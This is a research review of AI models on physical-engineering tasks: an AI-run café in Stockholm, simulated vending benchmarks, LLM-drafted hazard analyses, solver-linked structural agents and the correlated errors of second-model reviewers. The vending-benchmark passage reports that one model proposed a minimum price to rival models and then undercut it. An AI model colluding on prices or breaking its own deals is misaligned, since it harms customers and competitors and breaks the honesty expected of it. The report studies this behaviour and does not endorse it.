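In April 2026, the start-up Andon Labs put an agent based on Google's Gemini in charge of a café in Stockholm. According to the Associated Press (2026), the agent handled hiring and inventory while human baristas made the coffee. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of the agent's orders. In the first week, the agent ordered 120 eggs, although the café had no stove. When the staff pointed this out, it suggested cooking the eggs in the high-speed oven, where they would probably have exploded. Fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, so it ordered 22.5 kilograms of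 canned ones for the fresh sandwiches.

The missing stove is specific to one kitchen, and an agent could learn about it from an equipment list. Choosing the oven is a different kind of mistake, because cooking advice commonly warns about exploding eggs.

Other errors may have been failures of memory. The agent sometimes ordered bread too late, and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. It also bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the agent's limited context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. If old orders drop out of that window, the agent can't use them when it places new ones. Making the agent read a stock record before every order might fix that, even if its reasoning about physical things didn't improve.

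The commercial errors were at least as expensive. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that the agent placed ten orders with one supplier in 48 hours and wasted $106 on delivery fees. *הסיוט הגדול הגיע*, from the Israeli news site ynet, reports that the agent spent about $38,000 and took in $9,000 before Andon Labs switched it to GPT-5.5, which cut back on orders, perhaps too far. Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026), a Vietnamese news report that deserves some caution, says the agent stopped ordering pastries and fresh food to avoid waste, after which hungry customers left. Claude Sonnet 5.5's vending machines had a similar problem, with almost no waste but many empty shelves.

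New cafés often lose money under human managers too, and Andon Labs didn't run a human-managed café for comparison. The losses are therefore weak evidence that a person would have done better, but the decisions about the eggs and canned tomatoes were clear mistakes.

The shop that an AI agent ran in Anthropic's office is a more encouraging case. After the first phase of the experiment, Anthropic wrote that the agent was good at finding suppliers but made too many mistakes to run the shop. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, in which newer models and better tools largely eliminated loss-making weeks. One of the most effective changes was making the agent check prices and delivery times before answering a request, which led it to quote higher prices and longer waits that were more realistic. The same check would help with outdated lead times, as long as the supplier's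 website is up to date.

Many of the errors that remained were commercial or legal. The agent was ready to agree a price in advance for a large purchase of onions in January, a kind of contract that a 1958 US law forbids, and it offered someone a security job below the minimum wage. People delivered the goods and stacked the shelves, so the experiment gives little evidence of whether the agent could have planned that work.

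Simulated shops test long-term planning more than physical knowledge. *Vending-Bench* (2025) found that models often got worse over a long run even though each step was simple. Its successor lasts a simulated year and adds late deliveries and dishonest suppliers. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, but this is Andon Labs' estimate, not a score a person achieved. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (August 2026) describes a version in which three models competed. Claude Opus 5 came first with an average balance of $11,182, which isn't comparable with the $63,000 because competition lowers prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon undercut it. Price-fixing can be a crime in a real market, but this result doesn't measure what models know about physical goods.

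### Loads have weight, heat and chemistry

A model that controls stock well may not be able to plan a shipment. AutoVend represents a vending machine as space for 200 units and a delivery as a list of quantities, but someone loading a container also has to consider weight, temperature and how each item might affect the items next to it.

A container 12 metres long inside holds a 10-tonne machine centred 3 metres from the front and 4 tonnes of pallets centred 8 metres from the front. The load's centre of gravity is (10 × 3 + 4 × 8) / 14 = 4.4 metres from the front, which is 1.6 metres off the middle. The cargo fits and may be well within the weight limit, but the container will tilt when a crane lifts it from the middle. A reviewer couldn't spot this problem from a packing list that gives only quantities and total weight.

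Heat and chemistry are just as easy to leave out. A closed steel container in the sun gets much hotter than the outside air, which can ruin an adhesive that would survive the same voyage in a cooler season. An oxidizer (a chemical that makes other things burn more fiercely) and a flammable liquid may be safe to ship in separate containers, but if they share one, a leak could start a severe fire. Testing models on such loads would require giving them positions, temperatures and hazard classes, then checking whether they notice when one is missing.

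## How good are the hazard analyses that models write?

Noticing that an oxidizer and a flammable liquid share a container is a small part of hazard analysis. A full analysis can fill hundreds of worksheet rows, which a language model can draft in minutes. The drafts often read like an expert's, but researchers have found many wrong entries in them. In the largest test of 2026 models, the best result matched the experts' safety level in 53 per cent of cases. There is much less evidence on how many hazards the models leave out.

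### Three ways to search one tank

Suppose a pump feeds a flammable solvent into a tank through a valve, and a controller opens and closes the valve based on readings from a level sensor. Engineers could use any of three common methods to look for hazards in this system.

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team combines process quantities such as flow and pressure with guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse", then asks what could cause each deviation and what would follow. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts work out how each part can fail. They usually score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection.

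System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from the commands that control the system. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) lists four ways a command can be unsafe: it isn't given, it causes harm when given, it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or it stops too soon or lasts too long.

| Method | Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| HAZOP | What if there is more flow than intended? | The valve sticks open, the tank overflows and solvent reaches a hot motor. |
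| FMEA | How can the level sensor fail? | It freezes at a low reading, so the controller keeps filling the tank. |
| STPA | When is it unsafe to open the valve? | When a technician is inside the empty tank, cleaning it. |

No part has failed in the STPA example. The sensor correctly reports an empty tank and the controller correctly fills it. A good HAZOP or FMEA team might still think of this accident, but they wouldn't find it by listing broken parts.

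### HAZOP worksheets that resemble an expert's

*Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, a Llama model and a Gemini model on one piping diagram. Each model wrote complete HAZOP worksheets, which the researchers compared with one prepared by experts. All four models scored above 86 per cent for similarity to the expert worksheet, but only 19 to 37 per cent of their scenarios were valid.

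A worksheet can score well on similarity to past worksheets and still be mostly wrong. For example, "the tank overflows because the feed valve fails open" and "the tank overflows because the feed valve fails closed" differ by one word, but only the first makes physical sense. Firms should therefore be wary of any tool whose seller reports only similarity scores.

The models also relied heavily on procedures as safeguards. For the tank, a procedure might require an operator to check the level every hour. An overflow pipe that leads to a safe container would work even if the operator forgot.

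The range of 0.19 to 0.37 comes from Lee and colleagues, though *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) credits it to other researchers, apparently by mistake. The figures are weak evidence about current models because they were measured on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which date from 2024.

*Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation* (Liang and Sin, 2026) describes a system that writes about 200 worksheet rows in 20 minutes. A reviewer who spent three minutes on each row would need about ten hours to check them. Liang and Sin rely on experts' opinions of the drafts because few industrial HAZOPs are available for comparison.

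### Scores for failing parts

The results for FMEA are better. In *AI Powered Failure Mode and Effect Analysis in Safety Critical Industry*, a paper for the engineering society SAE, Diwakaruni and Krishnamurthy (2026) had general-purpose models build FMEA tables from diagrams of several car systems. The models identified signals and sorted components with 92 per cent accuracy, judged against answers validated by an expert. Their scores for severity, frequency and detection were 70 to 90 per cent accurate.

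Errors add up across a row, as they do across the hard constraints in design projects. If each score is right 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all three are right in only 51 per cent of rows. The models also did worse with poorly drawn diagrams and couldn't reliably propose new ways to detect a failure. For the frozen level sensor, one such way might be to add a second sensor of a different type and an alarm that sounds when their readings differ.

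Models can also identify failure modes that human analysts miss, as ChatGPT did in a study by Xu, according to the review *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025). Reading many useless suggestions could be justified if one of them identifies a serious failure that people overlooked.

### Current models and car hazards

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFARI*, ran the largest test of newer models. They took 3,000 hazard analyses that certified safety engineers had written for industrial car projects. In every case, the car produces unrequested drive force, but the road, weather, speeds and nearby people vary. Nine models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, described and rated the hazards in 1,000 of these cases, with three worked examples as a guide.

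ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronic systems in cars, uses three ratings:

- Severity (S), from 0 to 3, is how badly people could be hurt.
- Exposure (E), from 0 to 4, is how likely the car is to be in that situation.
- Controllability (C), from 0 to 3, is how hard it would be for the driver or others to avoid the harm.

A lookup table turns the ratings into a safety level, which determines how strict the design requirements are. If no rating is zero, the level depends only on their sum: 7 gives level A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D, the strictest. Anything else gets QM, meaning ordinary quality management is enough.

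In one case, a car is slowing towards a junction at 40 kilometres an hour, and a pedestrian or cyclist is crossing 33 metres ahead. The experts rated severity S3, exposure E4 and controllability C1, for a total of 8 and level B. A model gave the same severity and exposure but rated controllability C3, which raised the total to 10 and the level to D.

The experts' rating is easy to defend. The car covers about 11 metres a second, so a driver who reacts within a second and then brakes hard on a dry road can stop in about 20 metres. The unwanted drive force would lengthen that distance, but the driver has 13 metres to spare. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model based its rating mainly on how bad a collision would be and did not account for the room to avoid it.

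GPT-5.5 matched the experts' safety level in 41.5 per cent of cases. The highest accuracy was 53.3 per cent, from Qwen3.5-122B when it wrote out its reasoning first. But accuracy can be misleading when one level is much more common than the others. If 60 per cent of cases were QM, a program that always answered QM would be 60 per cent accurate without detecting any serious hazards.

The researchers therefore also calculated an F1 score for each level:

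F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of the model's answers at that level that are right, and R is the share of cases at that level that the model identifies. Averaging the scores for all levels gives rare levels as much weight as common ones. No case in the data reached level D. The program that always answered QM would score 0.75 on QM and 0 on A, B and C, for an average of 0.19. The best model, GPT-5.5, averaged only 0.26.

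Asking the nine models to write out their reasoning raised their combined rate of wrongly rating level A to C hazards as QM from 14.9 to 41 per cent. Among level C hazards, the most serious in the data, the rate rose from 10.8 to 39.2 per cent. This error can leave a dangerous fault without the safety requirements it needs, whereas rating a hazard too high wastes money.

A simple program with a handful of rules beat 12 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt on severity and 13 on controllability. One of its rules gave the highest severity whenever a pedestrian or cyclist was involved, or when the vehicles' speeds differed by at least 30 kilometres an hour. The program beat only five combinations on the final safety level and lost to all 18 on exposure. The best model result was better than the program's on every rating.

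The written descriptions were also weaker than they looked. Models usually named the right people at risk, but none scored above 0.20 out of 1 for reproducing the experts' chain of events. In one case, the experts described a car on a downhill road with another vehicle 33 metres ahead. The model wrote that the car was on a straight road and hit the vehicle in front. It left out the slope, which matters because gravity adds to the unwanted drive force. However, the scenario as printed in the paper doesn't mention a slope, so some of the scores may be low because the models weren't given the relevant facts.

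These results cover one type of fault in one industry. Companies also develop conventions for rating hazards, and three examples may be too few to convey them. Still, a firm that lets a model rate hazards without close review would take a large risk.

### Who found the hazards?

Most of the STPA studies used models from 2023 or 2024, so their error rates are out of date. The studies are still useful as evidence of how people and models worked together.

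In *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, Diemert and Weber (2023) asked ChatGPT 78 questions about a water heater much like the solvent tank. Sixty-four per cent of the responses contained something correct and useful, but 59 per cent contained something incorrect, so at least 18 responses contained both. In one response, ChatGPT wrote that the inflow valve doesn't affect the temperature of the water leaving the tank, but adding 10 litres of water at 10 degrees to 90 litres at 60 degrees cools the mixture to 55.

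The quality of the analyses fell as the heater became more complex. The share of incorrect words rose from 11 per cent for the simplest version to 36 per cent for the most complex, which had valves and a second feedback loop. Real plants are far more complex than either. Siddique reports that in a later study by Charalampidou and colleagues, experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 wrote.

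Correcting a model's hazard analysis can take longer than doing the work by hand. Thomas (2024), in *Using ChatGPT to do STPA*, gave ChatGPT the STPA handbook and asked for the hazards of a communications satellite. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the whole system, such as the satellite entering an unstable orbit, but ChatGPT kept listing faulty components. After 22 rounds of correction over two hours, it had produced two acceptable hazards, compared with three in the human results Thomas used for comparison. He estimates that a person would have needed about a tenth of the time. He used plain prompts and did not try to optimize them.

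Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) report a more favourable result in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*. They used ChatGPT to analyse an automatic emergency brake and a system that manages electricity demand, then compared the results with published expert analyses. Given a single brief instruction, ChatGPT found some new unsafe control actions but missed some that the experts had listed. When people guided it through STPA one step at a time, it found everything on the experts' list and more. The results were best when experts also analysed each answer before asking the next question.

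This is good evidence that experts with a model can improve on an existing analysis. It is weaker evidence that they outperform experts without a model, because a second team with more time might also have found additional hazards. ChatGPT's training data may also have included similar analyses, since emergency brakes are a common subject.

*Clever Hans in the Loop?* (Iyenghar, 2025) has the same difficulty. It tested ChatGPT on motorized gates, transport vehicles, weaving machines and printing presses under ISO 12100, the general standard for machine safety. After rounds of expert feedback, ChatGPT's results fully matched the reference answers for all four, and it suggested some extra scenarios. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its questioner's body language. An expert who can recognize a good analysis can keep correcting a model until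 its answer is right, so the final answer doesn't show that the model could have produced it without that help.

Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2024), in *Welcome Your New AI Teammate*, made a similar criticism of earlier studies and tried to avoid the problem. Their system took a description of a car function and produced a full hazard analysis without human help. They chose a function that steers around obstacles because there was little public material about it for GPT-4 to learn from. The analysis took less than a day, and they considered it a reasonable "version zero" for engineers to improve. However, members of the team that built the system also judged its output.

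Kaya, Bovell and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, found that ChatGPT and Gemini, working alone, didn't consider the system as a whole or build on their own earlier answers. This is a serious weakness in STPA, where each step uses the results of the last.

### A coherent accident and a flawed method

A model's analysis of a plant can be poor even when its knowledge of the plant is good. *From Checklists to Chatbots* (Hildebrandt and Arigi, 2025) tested Claude Opus 4.1 on human reliability analysis, which examines how operators could make mistakes during an accident and how likely those mistakes are. The model wrote two accident scenarios for a nuclear plant, both starting with a ruptured steam generator tube, and then analysed them with IDHEAS-ECA, a method developed by the US nuclear regulator.

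The model's accident scenarios were technically coherent, even though it had no plant documents. In the harder one, a valve stuck open and the plant lost its outside power supply. But two pressure settings may have come from different plant designs. That would resemble the error in the nuclear safety chapter discussed in the first section, which described features of other reactor types.

Two experts in IDHEAS-ECA found bigger problems in the analysis. The model skipped required steps, including a timeline and a breakdown of the operators' tasks. It treated cooling the reactor and lowering its pressure as separate actions that could fail, although each affects the other and analysts commonly model them together. It also mixed in terms from other methods. An engineer who knew nuclear plants but not IDHEAS-ECA could easily have found the result convincing.

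This was one analysis by a model now more than a year old. A newer model given the method's manual might do much better, although in Thomas's older test, ChatGPT had the STPA handbook and repeatedly failed to follow its rules.

### Why there is no answer key

A researcher can check a beam calculation against a correct answer, but Siddique argues that hazard analyses have none, for three reasons. Nobody can prove before a system goes into use that a list of its hazards is complete. Experienced engineers may also break down the same system differently, so five of them could produce five different fault trees (diagrams of how failures combine to cause an accident). And the severity of a failure depends on the setting. If a humanoid robot's arm moves unexpectedly, the danger is low in a supervised factory cell but critical in the home of someone with dementia, who may not react to a warning.

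Siddique concludes that these barriers are permanent. That seems right for completeness but too pessimistic for ratings. The cases used by Wu and colleagues specify the setting, and the two engineers who reviewed the answers agreed on about 90 per cent of them. A third engineer settled the rest. The two reviewers had trained on the same rules beforehand, so engineers from different companies would probably agree less. But disagreement on about 10 per cent of the answers can't explain why the models got about half or more of the safety levels wrong.

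Researchers also have to decide how to count partly right answers. Diemert and Weber counted a response towards their 64 per cent if any of it was correct and useful, but only 35 per cent of all the words in the responses were correct and useful. The second figure matters more to a firm that wants to save time, because somebody has to read the other words too.

### Wrong rows and missing rows

A reviewer can find a wrong row by reading it carefully, but a missing hazard has no row to read. Suppose the solvent tank has 20 hazards and a model writes 15 rows, 12 of them valid. A perfect check of those rows would remove the three invalid ones, but eight hazards would still be missing.

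Most of the studies give more evidence about wrong rows than about missing ones. Lee and colleagues report how many of the models' scenarios were valid, but that doesn't show what share of the plant's hazards the scenarios covered. The car benchmark gives the model both the fault and the situation, so it can't test whether the model would have identified them itself.

*An Intelligent Fault Diagnosis Method for General Aviation Aircraft* (2026) measured omissions more directly. Its language model wrote reports on aircraft engine faults, and the researchers checked how many of the causal chains in an existing FMEA the reports covered. A causal chain might run from a blocked fuel line to a loss of power. The model covered 34 per cent using only its own knowledge. When the researchers supplied knowledge from the FMEA, coverage rose to 71 per cent, but the reports still left out more than a quarter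 of the chains. Supplying past analyses therefore helps a great deal, but not with hazards that none of them mentions.

Models can miss hazards that arise from a combination of conditions. Iqbal (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment*, gave sensor readings to five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They were almost perfect when one reading passed its limit, but consistently gave no early warning when several readings were high and all still below their limits. Such a warning is sometimes justified. For example, many solvents expand by about 0.12 per cent for each degree of warming, so a tank that is 96 per cent full can overflow if it warms by 40 degrees, even if neither the level nor the temperature had set off an alarm. Whether a particular combination deserves a warning depends on the plant. Most of the models tested are old.

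Trying to reduce wrong rows can lead to more missing ones. Qi and colleagues compared a general prompt with one that spelled out the elements of an unsafe control action. The specific prompt raised the share of correct answers by about 6 percentage points but produced, on average, 1.5 fewer correct answers per command. If people will check the output anyway, the general prompt may be better, because deleting a wrong row is easier than thinking of a missing one.

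A firm can estimate how many hazards are missing from its analysis by having a model and a team of engineers search separately. Suppose the model finds 12 valid hazards and the team finds 15, with 9 in common. The model found 9 of the team's 15, or 60 per cent. If it also found 60 per cent of all hazards, there are 12 / 0.6 = 20 in total. Together the two searches found 18, so about two are still missing.

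This estimate is too low if some hazards are hard for both the model and the engineers to find, which is likely. It also fails if the engineers read the model's draft first, because the draft can narrow their search. They might then list all 12 of the model's hazards and only three others. The same calculation would give a total of 15, as if none were missing, even though five of the tank's 20 hazards were on neither list.

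## How far can engineering software and second models catch the errors?

Engineering software can recompute a bending moment, though it can't check for a hazard that nobody wrote down. Connecting a language model to a solver therefore removes many calculation errors. Most of the remaining errors are in the input the model gives the solver, and a second model catches only some of them.

### From a description to a solver's answer

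*Integrating Large Language Models for Automated Structural Analysis* (Liang, Talebi Kalaleh and Mei, 2025) describes a typical arrangement for flat building frames. It uses OpenSeesPy, a free finite element program that engineers control with short scripts.

1. The model reads a description of the frame and picks out the dimensions and material properties.
2. It writes the input file, which gives the position of every joint, the members that connect them, the supports and the loads.
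3. It adds instructions for drawing the results.
4. The solver runs the file and computes the movements and forces, and the model puts them in a report.

The solver does all the arithmetic in step 4, solves the equations, and has the difficult formulas built in. But step 2 can still introduce a wrong beam.

In OpenSeesPy, three digits describe how a support holds a joint. The digits 1, 1, 0 stop it moving sideways or vertically but let it rotate, and 1, 1, 1 stops the rotation too. The 4-metre beam from the first section needs 1, 1, 0 at one end and 0, 1, 0 at the other if it rests on two supports. If it is a cantilever, it needs 1, 1, 1 at the wall and no restraint at the free end. The solver returns a bending moment of 20 kNm for the beam on two supports and 80 kNm for the cantilever, each correct for the supports specified in the file.

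Units can go wrong in the same way, because OpenSeesPy works with numbers without units. Suppose a model enters the load in kilonewtons but the steel's stiffness in newtons per square metre. The bending moment comes out as 20, which looks right, but the deflection is a thousand times too small.

A solver rejects some bad files. If nothing stops a beam from sliding sideways, the equations have no unique solution and the program normally stops or gives a warning. But an ordinary linear analysis will return stresses for a beam loaded far beyond collapse, because its equations contain no limit on strength.

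### Good results on small structures

Three agents built this way have published results on structural problems:

| Agent | Test set | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Liu, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *A large language model-empowered agent for reliable and robust structural analysis* | 8 beam problems | over 99% |
| Liang and colleagues, with GPT-4o | 20 flat frames | 100%, best of three tries |
| Geng, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models for Automated Structural Analysis of 3D Frame Systems* | 10 three-dimensional frames, ten runs each | 90% |

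The beam agent gives the clearest evidence that a solver helps. Liu and colleagues found that Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, was too unreliable for engineering when it answered the questions itself, but got nearly everything right when it wrote OpenSeesPy code for a solver to run.

The 100 per cent score for flat frames overstates reliability, because Liang and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any of three attempts was right, and an engineer who doesn't know the answer can't tell which attempt that is. GPT-4 scored 85 per cent by the same measure with the same solver and instructions, so comparing the two scores shows the difference between the models, not the effect of adding a solver. When GPT-4o tried each of the 20 problems five times, it got all five attempts right on only nine. The published ranges imply that a single attempt was right between 75 and 83 per cent of the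 time.

The mistakes were in the input files. GPT-4o drew two bays (the spaces between columns) where the description specified three, and put sideways loads on every first-floor joint instead of only those on the left. It also reversed some vertical loads. In OpenSeesPy, the sign of a load spread along a member depends on which end of the member the file lists first, so a floor load can end up pointing upwards. The researchers gave the model a rule, based on structural engineers' practice, to check the order of the ends. On one frame with this problem, GPT-4o then got all ten runs right, up from seven.

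Geng and colleagues divided the work on three-dimensional frames among several agents. One splits the building into floors, others place the joints, beams, slabs and columns, and others add supports and loads. Ordinary code then checks that no joint appears twice, that every beam ends at a real joint and that every column is vertical. The finished file goes to SAP2000, a commercial solver, and a run counts as correct only if the checked results are within 1 per cent of those from a model the researchers built by hand.

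GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each asked to write the whole file in one go, got none of the ten frames right in any run. This was partly because of the file format, as SAP2000 could import only 4 per cent of GPT-5.4's files, and the two general models apparently lacked the command template that the agents had. But they also misplaced an open atrium and left out beams, which a template wouldn't fix.

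The agents' remaining errors were beam properties assigned to columns, and missing or unrequested loads. Code that checks only geometry misses all of these, but comparing the total force at the supports with the expected total load would catch many of the load errors. One example building has 564 square metres of floor over its three storeys, and each square metre carries 10 kilonewtons, so the supports must push up with 5,640 kilonewtons in total. If the agent leaves out the load on one 6 by 5.5 metre slab, the total is 330 kilonewtons short. This check can't detect beam properties assigned to a column, because the total load stays the same.

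All these tests were easy in that the descriptions followed a fixed template and gave every dimension, load and support in words. All ten three-dimensional frames also had rectangular grids and fixed bases. Realistic tests are rare. *What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?* (2026), a survey of simulation agents, describes one, MASSE, whose published case comes from a real structural project.

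A high success rate can also mean only that the program finished. *PDE-Agents* (2026) reports that its agents, which solve finite element problems, reached a success rate of 97.8 per cent after correcting their own failed runs. It also notes that similar agents for fluid flow, including one with a perfect record over more than 450 simulations, did not check their output against true material properties. A simulation of a steel plate will run without errors even if it uses the properties of aluminium. Retrying helps with crashes. In *Human-Enhanced Loop Modeling (HELM)* (2026), the success rate of an agent that models concrete bridge barriers rose from 40 to 80 per cent when it was allowed to retry. But a plausible wrong answer produces no error message to prompt another attempt.

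### Asking another model to look

A second model could compare the input file with the description and detect the missing bay or the reversed load, but only if it can detect errors that the first model missed. There is some evidence that different models do.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested how well models find errors in 30 items written by Claude Opus 4.6. The items were software, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. Claude, reviewing in a fresh session, found 56 of the 150 errors, and GPT-5.4 found 64. Both models found 35 of the same errors, so together they found 85, or 57 per cent. Two separate reviews by Claude found a combined 43 per cent.

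The better result may come more from GPT-5.4's ability than from its being a different model. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as one review by each model, and the difference was not statistically significant. GPT-5.4 also found 58 per cent of the false statements but only 21 per cent of the missing functions, which suggests that a second model may overlook many of the rows missing from a hazard worksheet.

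Reviews like these also take time to read. Only about three in ten of the reviewers' findings matched a planted error, although some of the others may have been real faults that nobody had planted. The study has other weaknesses. A program matched findings to errors without anyone checking the matches by hand, and some of Claude's original records are missing. The study covered only software, so we can't use it to estimate how many errors a model would find in a structural calculation.

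### The arithmetic of shared blind spots

Suppose each of two checkers misses a share p of errors. If their misses are unrelated, both miss the same error with probability p². If they tend to miss the same ones, the probability is higher. Let r be the correlation between their misses, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they miss exactly the same errors. The correlation is the excess over p² divided by its largest possible value, p(1 − p), so:

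share missed by both = p² + r·p(1 − p)

If two checkers each miss 10 per cent of errors (p = 0.1) and their misses are independent, 1 per cent of errors get past both. If their misses are correlated with r = 0.5, 5.5 per cent do. The second checker then catches 45 per cent of the errors that the first missed, instead of 90 per cent.

For two checkers with different miss rates p₁ and p₂, the chance that both miss an error is p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)), where r is the correlation between their misses. In Song's experiment, Claude missed 94 errors, GPT-5.4 missed 86 and both missed 65, so r was about 0.31.

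Other researchers have measured r directly for tasks where models judge text. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested newer models on choosing the better of two answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different companies and were right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were unrelated.

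If these correlations applied to two checkers that each miss 10 per cent of errors, the results would be:

| Correlation r | Source | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | unrelated misses | 1% |
| 0.31 | Song, planted errors in software texts | 3.8% |
| 0.39 | Kohli, nine models | 4.5% |
| 0.56 | Hossain and colleagues, three leading models | 6.0% |
| 1 | identical misses | 10% |

None of these figures comes from engineering, so the true r for misread supports or missing loads could be higher or lower. One reason for concern is that leading models from three different companies all got the geometric stiffness matrix wrong in FEM-Bench.

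Better models may share more of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that the more accurate ones were more likely to agree when both were wrong. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. As models improve, they stop making easy mistakes, and the questions they still get wrong may be hard for every model.

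This weakens the common method of asking several models and taking the majority answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5 per cent. Kohli estimates how many independent votes a panel is worth by dividing its size n by 1 + (n − 1)r. Nine models with r = 0.39 are worth about 2.2 independent votes. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9 per cent of the time.

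Disagreement between two models is more useful than agreement, and a weaker second model can produce more of it. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small open ones. If a strong model that is wrong 8 per cent of the time is paired with another strong model, the two share a wrong answer on 4.8 per cent of questions and disagree on about 6 per cent. If it is paired with a small model that is wrong 34 per cent of the time, they share a wrong answer on 3.6 per cent and disagree on 35 per cent. An engineer who looked into every disagreement would do more than five times as much work with the small model, and would catch about one more error in every 80 questions.

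Adding more rounds of similar checks also helps less than one might hope. Han (2026) calculates the effect in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*. (This is not the Han who led the work on Physical-Engineering's Last Exam.) Suppose half of all drafts are wrong and each check passes 30 per cent of the wrong ones. If the checks were independent, only 0.2 per cent of the drafts that passed five of them would be wrong. With a correlation of 0.3 between the checks, the figure rises to 4.7 per cent, because the errors that reach the later checks are mostly the kind that these checkers are bad at noticing.

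Some errors may get past every check of the same kind. If 10 per cent of the wrong drafts contain such errors, about 9 per cent of the drafts that pass will be wrong however many checks a firm adds. Han therefore recommends changing the kind of check, for example by using a calculation tool or a different source of evidence. His numbers come from theory and simulated data, but the reasoning applies to the misread beam. If the description doesn't mention that the beam is a cantilever, a tenth model reading the same description has no better chance of catching the error than the first.

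### A hazard analysis that checks itself

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that performs STPA, the hazard analysis method that looks at when each command could be unsafe. The tool combines fixed software checks with a second model.

The model first lists the possible losses, the hazards, the controllers and their commands. Ordinary code then creates a blank row for each of the four ways each command can be unsafe. The solvent tank in the previous section has two commands, opening and closing the valve, so it gets eight rows. The model has to fill in each row or explain why it doesn't apply, so it can't skip the question of whether opening the valve could hurt somebody.

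The tool then runs eight automatic checks for faults such as vague requirements, standards that aren't on a reference list, and missing links between hazards and requirements. It won't produce a PDF or send an email until the errors are gone or an engineer records a reason for overriding them. It can also run the analysis with other models and report where their results differ.

The blank rows solve the missing-row problem only for commands that the model listed. If the model omits a drain valve on the tank, the tool creates no rows for it. On the same three systems, one model produced an average of 45 unsafe control actions and another 183, probably in part because the second listed more commands. In one test, eight replies were cut off and the tool recorded those rows as not applicable. It logged the cutoffs, but a reader who saw only the worksheet could think someone had considered those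 hazards and ruled them out.

The tool can't check whether a hazard is real. When comparing models, it counts two entries as matching if they share at least 40 per cent of their main words. In the previous section's example, a tank overflows because the feed valve fails open in one entry and because it fails closed in the other. The two entries share five of seven main words, so the tool would report that the models agree.

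Tetteh and colleagues found evidence that written rules improve the model's behaviour. On 20 requests designed to provoke faults such as invented citations, 21 rules for safety analysis raised the average score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2. General instructions to be helpful, harmless and honest made no measurable difference. This is a good reason to give a model specific rules, but the researchers didn't compare the hazards the model found with an expert's list.

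### What the file can't show

A file can describe the wrong structure and still pass a solver, a geometry check and a second model's review. For example, the file may treat a frame's columns as fixed at the base when each one stands on a thin plate with two bolts and can rotate. If the beam across the top is very stiff, the real frame will sway about four times as far in the wind as calculated. For similar reasons, some professional rules stop a checker from reusing the designer's computer model, but a new computer model built from the same wrong description would have the same fault.

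Measurements can supply some of the missing facts without anyone relying on an engineer's feel for structures. A crew could push the finished frame sideways with a known force and measure how far it moves to find out whether the bases rotate. Laser scans record where columns stand, and radar can locate steel bars inside concrete. For the badly loaded container in the section on supply chains, scales under the four corners would show 8.9 tonnes of cargo on the front pair and 5.1 on the back, revealing the uneven load even if the packing list gives only the total.

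The model also has to use the measurement properly, which some models failed to do in the gauge problem. It would be safer for ordinary software to compare the measured value with the calculated one and stop the job if they differ by more than a set amount.

A measurement also shows what exists, which may not be what the design needed. A scan of the eight-storey building in the first section would have matched the drawings, because the building and the drawings lacked the same columns. Engineers make most design decisions before there is anything built to scan or test. They can test the ground earlier, but those tests describe the soil only where someone drilled.

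## What can a reviewer with hands-on experience see that a model cannot?

Solvers, second models and site measurements can all miss a condition that nobody thought to describe or measure. One proposal is to have domain experts with hands-on experience, such as structural engineers or warehouse managers, review the model's work. Proponents argue that people who have handled materials, walked sites and seen things fail will notice implausible results and think of conditions that no document mentions.

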